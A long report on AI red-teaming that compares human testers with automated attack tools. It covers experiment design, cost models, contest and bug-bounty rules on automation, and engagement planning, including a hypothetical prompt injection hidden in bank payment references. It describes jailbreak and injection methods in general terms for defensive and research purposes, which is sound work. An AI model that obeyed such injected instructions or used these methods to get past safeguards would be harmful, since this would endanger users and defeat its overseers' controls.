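No tester should attack the same scenario twice, because they would remember what had worked. Each tester would work under the first three conditions in random order, with different scenarios for each, and every scenario would appear equally often under each condition. The tool would get several fresh runs at every scenario. The study would not have testers type 800 prompts, because that would take about 40 hours per scenario at the rate of Zhang and colleagues' experts, who submitted about 20 attacks an hour.

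The organisers would need to count every prompt. In the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, participants tried attacks 271,588 times but submitted only 67,634 for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of the attempts and 12.8 percent of the submissions. A tool's log normally includes every failure, so counting only people's submissions would make them look about four times as efficient as they were. Testers also shouldn't be able to improve their averages by giving up early on difficult scenarios.

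People and tools would need the same brief, including the same facts about the defence, which would be a change from common practice. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that instructions for human testers tend to be long and to cover a particular field in which the testers are experts. Instructions for agents more often target harm in general. They may tell the agent to act as an expert, but say little about what the expert knows. If a person with a detailed medical brief beats an agent that has only been told to find harmful replies, the brief may be the reason.

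Information about the defence can matter just as much. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search succeeded against a defence called MELON 76 percent of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95 percent of the time with them.

The results should include both individual and group success. To compare groups fairly, the researchers could repeatedly draw five testers and five tool runs at random and count how many scenarios each group broke, then do the same with groups of 20. This would show whether a crowd wins because its members are better or because there are more of them. It would also reduce the influence of a few exceptional people, who seem to have had a disproportionate effect on that contest's results.

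Two attackers can break the same number of scenarios but expose different weaknesses, so comparing success rates would still leave out part of what a red team wants to know. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which AI models attacked an ordinary computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in on 85 percent of its runs and GPT-4o-mini on 56 percent, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A team looking for as many weaknesses as possible might prefer GPT-4o-mini despite its lower success rate.

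The experiment would also have to be much larger than the 29-scenario comparison. According to the same study, 30 runs per attacker give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of roughly 50 and 86 percent. To detect a difference between 69 and 75 percent equally reliably, researchers would need nearly 900 scenarios per attacker if each attacker had a separate set. Testing both on the same scenarios would reduce that number by an amount that depends on how often one succeeds where the other fails.

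## When should a team use people, tools or both?

Different questions about a target need different kinds of testing, so a red team can choose its methods without knowing whether people or tools are better attackers in general. OpenAI uses manual, automated and mixed methods, and brings in outside experts for both manual and automated testing. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* treats the threat model and the choice of software as two key decisions. Choosing software is much easier once a team has decided what it needs to learn.

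### Has a known weakness come back?

A tool that reruns a stored set of successful attacks is best for checking new versions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every new version pass the full set before release.

One run isn't enough to show that a model passes. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) describe an attack agent developed at Microsoft that rewrites its own attack program. When they replayed its successful prompts, only about 29 percent worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43 percent on o4-mini. At the 29 percent rate, a team would have to replay a prompt nine times to bring the chance of missing an unfixed weakness below 5 percent.

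The success rate for the full set was much steadier, with a standard deviation of less than two points between runs. A team can therefore compare overall rates after each update and save the repeated tests for the weaknesses that matter most. Before reporting a weakness as fixed, the team should also try new variants of the attack.

### Will a defence survive a determined attacker?

Testing a defence calls for skilled people and an adaptive tool, both with full details of that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people found weaknesses that the automated search missed, while in Zhang and colleagues' study, tools found some that experts missed.

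The best attack matters more than the average one when comparing people with tools. Nasr and colleagues point out that open contests attract many inexperienced people and repeat submissions, so an average can make human attackers look weaker than they are. They also note that a tool may need far more attempts than a person and still finish sooner. A limit on money or working days is therefore fairer than a limit on attempts, and closer to the limits a real attacker faces.

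One confirmed break shows that the defence can fail. If no attack succeeds, the team should report exactly what the defence withstood, such as three experienced testers for a week each and ten fresh runs of an automated search adapted to the defence. The result is stronger evidence if the same people and tool have recently broken a comparable defence, because that shows they were capable of succeeding.

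### Are there harms nobody has listed?

People should lead the search for harms that aren't yet on a team's list, preferably people whose lives and jobs differ from the developers'. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) distinguishes searching a fixed list of harms from extending it. Software can search a list faster than people can, but Gaikwad argues that it cannot identify what the list is missing.

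He draws a comparison with bank security. Cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics that protected cash machines, but a 1993 survey found that almost all the fraud came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and attacks on human procedures. Researchers from other backgrounds later found classes of attack that the cryptographers had treated as out of scope.

Gaikwad's argument is strong against a fuzzer with a fixed set of questions but weaker against tools that generate their own goals, such as OpenAI's. He accepts that he would be wrong if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found local harms as often as testers who knew the place, but he doesn't test this.

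A list can also restrict human testers. Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described lists of risks that had turned from flexible guides into rigid scripts. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports 22,500 simulated attacks that tested different briefs. Briefs that named a broad area of harm, or one very specific harm, led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks succeeded more often when briefs included examples and less often when they included definitions of harm. Language models carried out these attacks, so people might respond differently to the briefs.

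A sensible compromise is to give some testers the product without a list of failures to look for, then add whatever they find to the list that the tools search for. No amount of testing can prove that the list is complete, but the team can record how many new kinds of failure each tester finds and keep recruiting people with different backgrounds until several in a row find none.

### Could a user get dangerous expert help?

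Specialists need to decide what counts as dangerous help and check the results, while tools can give them more conversations to choose from. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), which relied on automated judging, acknowledges that it takes specialised expertise to tell whether some flagged replies are really harmful.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes Scale AI's approach in cybersecurity. Its graders first score the request without seeing the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then ask what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. A user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, while one who gets working code may only need a target. Scale also has cyber experts examine what a coding agent builds, and it counts refusing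 a legitimate request as a failure. The company sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in recommending experts, but its scoring method still makes sense.

In *Beyond manual red teaming*, Clarke (2026) reports a small experiment on what a tool can add to expert testing. His company, Faculty, built the tool, ARES, which writes opening questions on a topic, holds conversations with the target model and scores them. An expert can take over at any point. Seven biology specialists from SecureBio tested two open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, using ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another.

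ARES produced hundreds of conversations across the specialists' sessions. When they worked by hand, the specialists had a median of five conversations per session, though some ran to 50 messages. Both models scored significantly higher for willingness to help with hazardous aims when the specialists used ARES, but not all the increases on other measures were significant. The extra conversations gave the models more chances to show willingness, so the higher scores don't mean that ARES wrote better prompts. The specialists still found manual work better for creative or highly contextual questions, and had mixed trust in the automatic scores.

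Clarke leads safety work at Faculty, which offers ARES to clients, so he has an interest in the tool doing well. He does say that the sample was small and that Faculty has not yet established whether ARES works on models with strong safeguards.

For a positive finding, a specialist should confirm that the model's reply would take a user materially closer to causing harm. A negative finding needs specialists with enough time to follow up, a wide automated search, and tests of the model with any tools its users will have.

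### Does the risk vary by language or user group?

Software can send the same requests in many languages, and native speakers can then check the translations and replies. Gaikwad tried the automated part on a laptop in about two hours. He took 100 requests from HarmBench, had a program translate them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and sent all the versions to Llama 3.1 8B. A small classifier judged the replies.

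He excluded 25 requests about copyright because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, and that inability would have looked like safe behaviour. For the other 75, the classifier flagged no English replies and 35 of the 375 replies in other languages.

The difference is unlikely to be chance if the replies are independent, but they may not be, because they answer the same 75 requests in five translations. No native speaker checked the flagged replies, and the classifier may make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Even in English, the true rate could be as high as about 4 percent. This inexpensive probe justifies further investigation, but it doesn't reliably measure how much riskier each language is.

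It also started from an English list of harms, so it couldn't find local harms missing from that list. Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a stronger design for finding such harms, which uses queries from 155 African specialists. UbuntuGuard found that English-centred tests overstated models' safety in other languages.

Before claiming that risk differs between languages, a team should have native speakers review the prompts and replies, and should test enough requests to rule out chance. The native speakers should also write some requests themselves, since translation can lose slang, political references and local euphemisms. To test for differences between user groups, the team can change only the group that a request mentions, then compare the replies with help from members of those groups.

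### What each method costs

The cost of testing is a simple sum:

total cost = set-up + queries + tester hours + checking

Checking means the time people spend confirming the hits that a tester or a judge reports. The example below assumes a team makes 400 attempts on every release and pays $140 an hour, roughly what Zhang and colleagues' experts cost. Manual testers submit 20 attempts an hour, as those experts did. Each hit takes three minutes to check. The other figures are invented for illustration.

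| Cost | By hand | With a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, paid once | 5 hours: $700 | 80 hours: $11,200 |
| Queries per release | $4 | $20, including the automated judge |
| Tester time per release | 20 hours: $2,800 | 2 hours: $280 |
| Checking per release | 20 hits, 1 hour: $140 | 40 hits, 2 hours: $280 |
| Total after one release | $3,644 | $11,780 |
| Total after five releases | $15,420 | $14,100 |

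The tool costs $10,500 more to set up but saves $2,364 per release, so it pays for itself on the fifth release ($10,500 ÷ $2,364 ≈ 4.4).

The result depends heavily on set-up and maintenance time. A ready-made scanner that takes eight hours to set up would save time from the first release. But if the 80-hour tool also needed ten hours of repairs every time the application changed, it wouldn't save time overall until the eleventh release.

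Teams are also tempted to run many more queries when each one is cheap. Suppose the same team makes 10,000 attempts per release at five cents each, and the judge flags 288 replies. The queries cost $500, and the tester's two hours cost $280. Checking the flagged replies takes more than 14 hours and costs about $2,000, or 72 percent of the test's total cost. If two people must check each one, the checking cost doubles.

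Published figures suggest this is realistic. Dheekonda and colleagues' agent produced 573 findings in about three hours, or roughly one every 19 seconds. At three minutes per finding, a person would need nearly 29 hours to check them all.

Gautam and colleagues spent $115.85 on model queries over about 15.4 hours and counted 837 successful attacks. Model judges accounted for 54 to 72 percent of the spending in their two runs. Having people check all 837 attacks at the same pace and pay would cost almost $5,900, about 50 times as much as the queries.

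A team can reduce this work by grouping near-identical hits and checking a few from each group, but it may miss differences within a group. The calculation also leaves out the strain on testers, who may have to read more harmful replies when software produces the conversations. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should protect testers' well-being and expertise.

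### People explore, tools vary, people check

The usual advice is for people to find new kinds of attack, tools to produce variations, and people to check the results. This gives people and tools the work each does well, but the tools can vary only the attacks that people have found.

Some teams start with tools instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts automated fuzzing before human testing, so experts can look for the multi-step and context-dependent attacks the tools missed. This order makes sense for an ordinary chatbot, because a tool can quickly try many attacks that have worked on other chatbots. For an unusual product, people may need to go first, because nobody has a good set of attacks for a tool to start from.

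In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published an account of testing 100 generative AI products. As the number of products grew, testing entirely by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT to support its testers' judgement and creativity. It credits PyRIT with helping it find serious weaknesses faster and cover more risks. The account is useful evidence of why a large team automates, although Microsoft is assessing its own tool.

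Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, report a test that seems to support combining human and machine work. One of their agents chooses attacks from a library. Another reads recent research papers, writes code for promising attacks and combines ideas into new ones. They tested three versions of the library on Llama 3.1 70B:

| Attack library | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks only | 75% |
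| Machine-proposed attacks only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

The paper's text gives 86 percent for the combined library, but two of its tables give 82 percent, so the lower figure is probably correct. If the test used the same 240 HarmBench requests as the main experiment, the combined library beat the machine-proposed attacks by about ten requests. The combined library held 12 attacks, compared with four in the human set and eight in the machine-proposed set, so it may have done better simply because the agent had more attacks to choose from.

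The labels are misleading too. One of the four "human" attacks is PAIR, in which a model writes the prompts. The machine-proposed attacks include methods that people had already published, such as asking about a forbidden subject in the past tense. No human testers took part in any of the three conditions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to divide work between people and tools.

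Another result from the study fits the usual advice better. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a jailbreak written by one expert succeeded on 14 percent of requests, while PAIR and TAP succeeded on 4 and 5 percent. AutoRedTeamer, which had the expert's jailbreak in its library, succeeded on 28 percent. The study doesn't show how much of that success came from the jailbreak, but the tool plausibly built on the expert's discovery.

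The Crucible data don't prove that mixing is best, since users chose when to switch methods and the mixed pairs did worse than the purely automated ones. A proper test would give several teams the same budget and targets, assign each team a different order of work, and count the distinct weaknesses each one confirmed.

### How the balance shifts with stronger targets

Stored attacks become less useful as targets improve. Scale AI sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models in September 2026. The worst model, an open-weight one, gave harmful answers to 44 percent of them, while the two best closed models did so for less than 1 percent. A developer of one of those two models would learn little from running the same set again, except whether an old weakness had returned.

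Adaptive tools still work against harder targets, but each success can cost more. Gautam and colleagues' agent spent about seven cents on queries per successful attack against four moderately defended models, and about 29 cents against two that were harder to break. At these prices a team could easily afford more attempts, but it would have more false hits to check.

Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a team testing a stronger target model may need a stronger attacker model. The team should also move some of its testers' hours from writing routine prompts to devising new attacks and checking outputs. More capable targets can produce work that fewer people are qualified to judge, so the team may need to book specialists before it starts the automated run.

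## What do current rules say about automated tools?

Rules on automated tools differ between organisations, and a company may ban them from one event and allow them in the next. Competitions have the strictest bans, while Microsoft, as a cloud provider, is more concerned with how much traffic a test creates. Several bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, don't mention testers' tools on their public pages. The wording of rules changes often, so testers should check the current version.

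### Contests for human attackers

Gray Swan's general rules, as of June 2025, prohibit "automated tools, scripts, or bots to generate or submit jailbreaks" for reasons of fairness and authenticity. The ban covers both writing and sending, so a contestant who pasted in a prompt written by software would break it. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a large contest held in March and April 2025, had much the same rule.

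Gray Swan had good reason to worry about fairness in that contest because of the way it awarded prizes. It divided $45,000 among contestants in proportion to their successful attacks, and paid $300 to the first person to break a model on every target behaviour in a weekly round. Someone using a fast script could have taken much of that money from people who wrote their prompts by hand. The ban removed this advantage but left others, such as having more free time.

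At DEF CON 33, a hacking conference in August 2025, Gray Swan ran a smaller contest under the rule "Manual Only". It said the rule was there because the event was about human skill. Contestants could make unlimited attempts, and judges awarded four $250 prizes for qualities such as elegance and creativity. There was no prize for speed, so a script would have helped less than in the agent contest.

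A manual rule also makes sense when researchers want to know how people attack. If some prompts come from software, the records can't show what an unaided person can do. But NIST, the US standards institute, values these competitions as a way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. A ban on tools is a drawback for that purpose because real attackers can use them, so a manual contest may understate the risk.

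In August 2025, Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a series of weekly challenges, had a narrower rule that let contestants use AI to help write jailbreaks but required them to send every message themselves. The results therefore come from people working with AI help at roughly human speed.

The narrower rule is also easier to enforce. An organiser can look for scripts in the volume and timing of messages, as Dreadnode did with its Crucible logs. The text of a prompt is much weaker evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it. One contestant told Gray Swan that he had asked Claude to write the fake system prompt for a jailbreak, which ran to 4,225 words. The Proving Ground's rules would allow this, but a rule that contestants must craft every submission manually probably would not.

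### Contests that allow or supply tools

The organisers of the 2024 generative AI contest at DEF CON took the opposite approach and gave entrants software for automated testing. CSET published an account by a researcher who won the prize for best single submission. Entrants had to find flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes a model's strengths and weaknesses. Some of the card's claims were statistical, for instance that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

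One harmful reply doesn't contradict a claim that the model refuses 95 percent of such questions. If the true rate were 90 percent, an entrant would need about 300 replies to detect the difference fairly reliably. The organisers required hundreds of samples for the hardest tier.

Entrants could submit reports through Inspect or through Crucible, whose ordinary challenges accept both scripts and manually typed prompts. The prize-winner found Crucible easier to use but considered Inspect's automatic testing a huge help to anyone who learned it. His submission used 20 prompts about invented legal documents and included statistics on how often they worked. The submission led to a new model card warning about professional advice. A manual-only rule would have made this kind of evidence very slow to collect.

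Gray Swan has also allowed automation when it suited the research. In its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, held in November and December 2025, contestants broke into computer networks with their own hacking tools or by guiding an AI agent. The organisers wanted to measure how much AI helps attackers, so they had to allow it. They still prohibited interference with other contestants and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that others can't use it.

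### Fuzzing a network service and fuzzing prompts

Rules written for ordinary security testing can be confusing because "fuzzing" refers to two different activities. A network fuzzer sends malformed requests to a service, such as a message whose stated length doesn't match its contents, and checks whether the software crashes, hangs or handles the request wrongly. It can often send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. A crash is useful to the tester, but it also takes a shared service down for other users.

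A prompt fuzzer sends correctly formed requests containing text that might get past a model's defences. The web server handles them like any other requests, and the service keeps running after a successful attack. Each new prompt usually depends on the result of the previous one, which limits the fuzzer's speed.

Dheekonda and colleagues' attack agent, for example, averaged about 0.7 trials per second. If every trial transferred 10 kilobytes of text, its three-hour run would have transferred about 77 megabytes, roughly as much as two minutes of high-definition video.

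Most of the load from prompt fuzzing falls on the processors that run the model. A short prompt can trigger a very long answer or a long chain of searches by an AI agent, so the number of requests can be a poor measure of that load. A provider worried about this would do better to limit how much text the model processes or how many requests a tester can have running at once.

### Microsoft's limit on traffic

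As of July 2026, Microsoft's rules of engagement for its online services prohibit "network-intensive fuzzing or automated testing that generates excessive traffic". Microsoft doesn't define "excessive" or give a maximum number of requests. In the same rules, it encourages customers to fuzz the virtual machines they rent in its Azure cloud. It also encourages testers to try to break out of the boundaries of AI systems, including by bypassing the restrictions in a system prompt.

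Microsoft also publishes a shorter guide to testing on Azure. In April 2026, it listed fuzzing as a standard test that customers could run on their own endpoints, the addresses where an application receives requests. It prohibited only denial-of-service tests. By June, Microsoft had also prohibited network-intensive fuzzing, even with the owner's authorisation, but it still listed endpoint fuzzing as a standard test.

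The two statements are compatible because Microsoft allows the method but limits the traffic. The guide only summarizes the rules of engagement, which take precedence, so Microsoft may have lengthened it to match those rules rather than to tighten its policy.

The ban on excessive traffic applies to a prompt fuzzer because it is automated testing, even if it sends one request at a time and so isn't network-intensive in the ordinary sense. The wording doesn't specify how much traffic is excessive. The Azure guide itself gives no limit on prompts, but it refers people who test AI systems to separate guidance on planning red-teaming for language models and to a training series.

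Limiting traffic protects a shared service better than banning fuzzers. A traffic limit also applies to careless load tests that involve no fuzzing, and it allows slow prompt fuzzers to run. The rule's main weakness is its vague wording. A cautious team may test too little, and a bold one may discover the limit only when Microsoft intervenes.

Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt any test, including a valid one. Testers haven't needed its advance approval to test on Azure since June 2017, but outside testers must have written authorisation from the customer who owns the application. They can send this authorisation to Microsoft if its abuse detection flags their work. The rules also apply to a team that runs its tools on Azure to attack a system hosted elsewhere.

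### Other customers' data

Microsoft forbids testers from accessing data they have no right to, such as customer documents, training data and model weights. Anyone who comes across such data by accident must stop, report it and delete it. Microsoft also prohibits any use of a vulnerability beyond the initial proof that it exists.

Banning automation would do little to protect this data, because one typed prompt may be enough to make an assistant reveal another customer's file. But automation can make a leak worse, because a fuzzer that exposed somebody's records could count this as a success and go on exposing more. That would break Microsoft's rule even at one request a minute. A team that runs a fuzzer on a live service therefore needs a way to stop it at the first sign of other people's data.

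OpenAI's security bounty has similar rules. As of November 2025, testers could interact only with their own accounts unless OpenAI authorised otherwise, and had to stop if a flaw exposed data belonging to others. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a June 2026 guide for companies running bounty programmes on HackerOne's platform, recommends letting testers work in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system filled with dummy data. A sandbox reduces the risk from both manual and automated testing.

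### Bounty programmes for AI models

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. Anthropic judges each jailbreak on a set of harmful biology questions. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but accepts reports of attacks that hijack its AI agents. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $100 to $30,000 for security flaws in its AI assistant. The *Program Scope* of 0DIN, a bounty programme at Mozilla, covers models from many companies and offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety restrictions.

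The table gives the conditions on their public pages.

| Programme | Date of version | Testers' tools | Request rates | Accounts and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16 March 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Application and non-disclosure agreement; free access to a test model, for authorised red-teaming only |
| OpenAI safety bounty | 25 March 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Application through the programme |
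| Microsoft Copilot | 20 October 2026 | No rule of its own | No rule of its own; the rules of engagement apply | Personal test account, with "MSOBB" in its name where possible |
| 0DIN | June 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Automated tools may be restricted even if a programme's public rules don't mention them. Anthropic invites accepted applicants to a private programme on HackerOne, which may have rules that the public can't see. 0DIN pays for flaws in models that other companies run, and those companies may restrict automated use in their own terms. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's safety bounty follows the rules of its security bounty, with several additions. Testers in the safety bounty would therefore also have to use their own accounts and avoid disrupting systems.

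OpenAI invites reports of ways to bypass its anti-automation controls, but this doesn't give testers permission to use a bypass to run a fuzzer.

Some programmes require evidence that is tedious to collect by hand. For example, OpenAI requires that attacks that hijack an agent work at least 50 percent of the time. If a tester tried an attack ten times and succeeded five times, its true success rate could plausibly be from 19 to 81 percent. A script that replayed the attack 100 times would give a much more precise estimate, so it's worth asking OpenAI whether testers may use one.

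The Copilot programme also comes under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on 20 November 2026. Microsoft accepts there that scanners and other automated tools are common in security work but notes that they produce many false positives. It therefore pays for a finding from a tool only if the tester adds analysis showing that an attacker could exploit it.

Microsoft promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its bounty terms, but it can't make that promise for other companies. This limit could affect tests of applications that pass prompts to another company's model. Microsoft tells testers to ask before doing anything its policy doesn't address, and says asking first will count in their favour if it has to decide whether they acted in good faith.

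### Limits that protect reviewers

Another reason to restrict automation is that people have to read the resulting bounty reports. According to HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave*, large volumes of AI-driven submissions began arriving in February 2026. From July to September, HackerOne introduced identity checks for people submitting to bounty programmes and expanded the use of AI agents to close spam and duplicate reports.

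HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, as of November 2026, encourages testers to use AI throughout their research, including to discover vulnerabilities. But it doesn't allow "hackbots", its term for automated hacking agents, to operate fully autonomously. A human expert must confirm every vulnerability before submitting it. This helps protect reviewers by reducing the number of bad reports, without limiting how testers search.

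HackerOne seems to take the submission of large numbers of unverified reports seriously. The minimum penalty is a final warning for the first offence and a 12-month ban for the second. For unsafe testing or degrading a service, the minimum penalties begin with education and reach a 12-month ban only at the fifth offence. HackerOne can impose harsher penalties in either case.

Clients can set stricter limits on automation, request volume and speed. HackerOne's terms, which took effect on 11 May 2026, bind testers to a client's policy when they submit a report to that client (HackerOne, 2026). The terms also limit each tester to one account, so testers can't open several to get around per-account limits.

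HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since the same date, adds a rule for firms that test through the platform. They may not put confidential information from the platform, including details of vulnerabilities, into third-party AI tools without permission. An attacker model or automated judge hosted by another company could receive such information, so a firm could break the rule even with a tool that sends very few prompts.

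It's hard to know how many clients ban automation. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) sorted 590 programmes by their written policies:

| Policy on automation | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | 131 | 22.2% |
| Discouraged or limited | 198 | 33.6% |
| Not mentioned | 259 | 43.9% |
| Expressly allowed, with a rate limit | 2 | 0.3% |

These figures are only a rough guide. The developers of pwnkit, an automated hacking tool, classified the policies by searching for words such as "scanner" and "fuzz", and haven't published the data. The count covers HackerOne programmes in general, so it doesn't show how common bans are in programmes for AI models.

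The pwnkit audit warns that automation isn't permitted just because a policy doesn't mention it. HackerOne permits AI tools across its platform but prohibits excessive traffic, without giving a numerical limit. If a client's policy doesn't mention automation, a tester should ask before running anything that sends many requests.

### Encouraging tools and paying for queries

HackerOne's guide for clients who want an AI system tested is much more favourable to automation than many of the policies in that count. It recommends that clients share any prompt-fuzzing tools they have, tell testers what the rate limits are and how to request a change, and set the limits high enough for thorough testing. For HackerOne's shorter, expert-led engagements, its June 2026 guidance, *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, advises clients to name any restricted techniques when they define the scope.

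HackerOne sells these services and benefits when they produce findings, but its point about rate limits is sound. A low limit can rule out a tool that the written rules allow. Yu and colleagues' fuzzer needed about 225 queries per question on GPT-3.5. If a service allowed 60 queries an hour, the fuzzer would have to run continuously for almost 16 days to get through 100 questions.

None of these organisations gives the cost of computing as a reason to ban tools. Anthropic covers this cost for its accepted testers by giving them free access to a model. A spending limit for each tester would control the expense more precisely than a ban on scripts, because a person who pastes in long documents all day can easily cost more than a script that sends a few hundred short prompts.

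## How are tool limits set for a particular engagement?

Published rules set the outer limits on a test, but the client and the red team must still agree on the tools for each engagement. Planning is the first phase in OWASP's October 2026 manual. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, reports that teams following the July draft set their rules of engagement during planning, before gathering information about the target. An earlier guide from OWASP (2025) recommends that these rules cover approved tools and techniques, data handling, emergency procedures and the permissions the team needs.

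Suppose a bank has built an assistant that can answer customers' questions, look up their transactions and transfer money between their own accounts. The assistant runs on a language model that another company hosts. Before opening the assistant to all customers, the bank offers a red team a staging copy, a separate version of the application with invented customers and accounts.

### Whose permission the team needs

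The bank can permit attacks on its own application, but its consent doesn't bind the other companies involved. The staging copy has its own database, yet it probably sends prompts to the same hosted model as the live assistant. If so, the hosting company's rules would also apply to the test.

| Party | What it can permit | What the bank's test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Attacks on its own application and data | The bank's signed permission for the staging copy and test accounts |
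| Provider hosting the target model | Heavy traffic and attempts to get forbidden content | A check of the provider's testing rules, and written permission for anything they don't allow |
| Owners of connected systems | Attacks that reach those systems | Consent from the supplier of the transaction search, or a dummy search in its place |
| Provider of the attacker model | Use of its model to write attacks | The provider's permission, or an open model on the bank's own machines |

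The attacker model's provider may forbid its customers to generate attacks, and it can suspend the team's account halfway through a test that the bank has approved. This provider is easy to overlook because nobody is attacking its systems. The team could lose access in the same way to a judge that runs on another company's service.

GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* describe how the software company handles permission for attacks on its own systems. Outside systems that GitLab uses for business are in scope, but the red team often needs the owners' consent. Some systems require approval from GitLab's lawyers, and work laptops are out of scope unless their users agree.

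A client also needs to list everything its assistant can do. If the staging copy can send real email, a successful attack could message a real person. HackerOne asks clients to identify any third-party AI services in the workflow and any backend systems that testers may touch.

### What legal protection covers

A hired tester's main protection is written permission from everyone whose systems the test affects. Good-faith protections matter more when someone tests without a contract, or when an attack reaches something the contract didn't cover.

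In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, for accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles, the policy does not affect civil claims under the Act, so a company could still sue. The analysis adds that the policy's comments stress technical barriers, as well as contract terms, in deciding whether someone exceeded their authorised access. Getting round a rate limit without permission could therefore count against a tester.

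The policy may also leave out some AI red-teaming. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The bank's assistant clearly has a security flaw if it reveals another customer's balance, but giving worse advice to customers from one ethnic group may not count as one, even though a red team would want to test for it.

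In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, grants them limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and agrees to support them if a third party makes a claim over authorised research. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the bank adopted it, testers would have protection for their work on the assistant, but the safe harbour would not bind the company that hosts the model.

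Before GitHub gives an affected third party details from a tester's report, it tells the tester and deals with this gap by getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action.

Testers also need to check which safe harbour a programme has adopted. According to HackerOne, new programmes on its platform get the safe harbour for ordinary security research by default but must choose the AI version separately. Neither version adds any systems to a programme's scope. HackerOne also recommends that a company neither decide on its own whether a tester acted in good faith nor withdraw protection after the work is done.

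Researchers cited by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, said in February 2025 that AI safety research lacked protections comparable to those for software security. Developers' own terms can also restrict testing. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy limits testers to the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. A tester would therefore be wise to ask the developer before repeating an attack 100 times to measure its success rate.

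In May 2026 Computer Weekly reported that the UK government had included reform of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in its National Security Bill. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told the magazine that the Act's broad provisions on unauthorised access were never designed for automated scanning or red-teaming by AI agents. But The Record quoted Jen Ellis, an adviser to the British government, who called the proposed protection "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. A team with testers or targets in several countries therefore needs legal advice for each country.

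### Threat, access and tools

*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an article from the AI Research Center, recommends first naming the decision that a test will inform and who will make it. At the bank, the head of digital services has to decide whether to release the assistant. She is worried about two attackers. One is a customer with an ordinary account and a script. The other is a stranger who makes a tiny payment to a customer and hides instructions in the payment reference, which the assistant will read when it looks up transactions.

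The team's tools determine which of these attackers it can imitate. CSET compares this to testing a bank vault. A team with lockpicks can test the locks, and a team with personnel files can test whether someone could talk an employee into opening the door. Carrying lockpicks might spoil the second test by making the employee suspicious. A scanner that types stored prompts into the chat window can't test payment references, so a clean scan would be no evidence that the assistant handles them safely.

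The next step is to decide what access the testers get. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. It also advises attacking through the application rather than prompting the model directly, so that the test includes the application's filters. The bank gives the testers ordinary customer accounts and postpones updates to the staging copy until they finish.

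The bank also lets the testers send requests to its transfer service without going through the model. If the only thing preventing a forbidden transfer is a line in the assistant's instructions, a prompt injection may get past it. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends testing the service's own access controls separately. If the service accepts a transfer the customer has no right to make, the bank has a serious flaw, however reliably the model refuses such requests.

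The team now chooses Microsoft's PyRIT and writes code to place instructions in payment references. The agreement names the version of PyRIT, the attacker model and the judge, because changing any of them could change the results. The team also needs to check what its tools record. As CSET notes, a single success rate doesn't show the differences between individual prompts and replies, while a full log can be too long to use. The bank asks for a complete log and a separate result for each scenario.

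### Budget, data and logs

The team writes 30 scenarios and allows up to 800 queries for each, the same limit that Nasr and colleagues set for their automated search. One query is one message to the assistant or one planted payment reference, so a ten-turn conversation uses ten queries. The time needed is:

hours = scenarios × queries per scenario / (queries per minute × 60)

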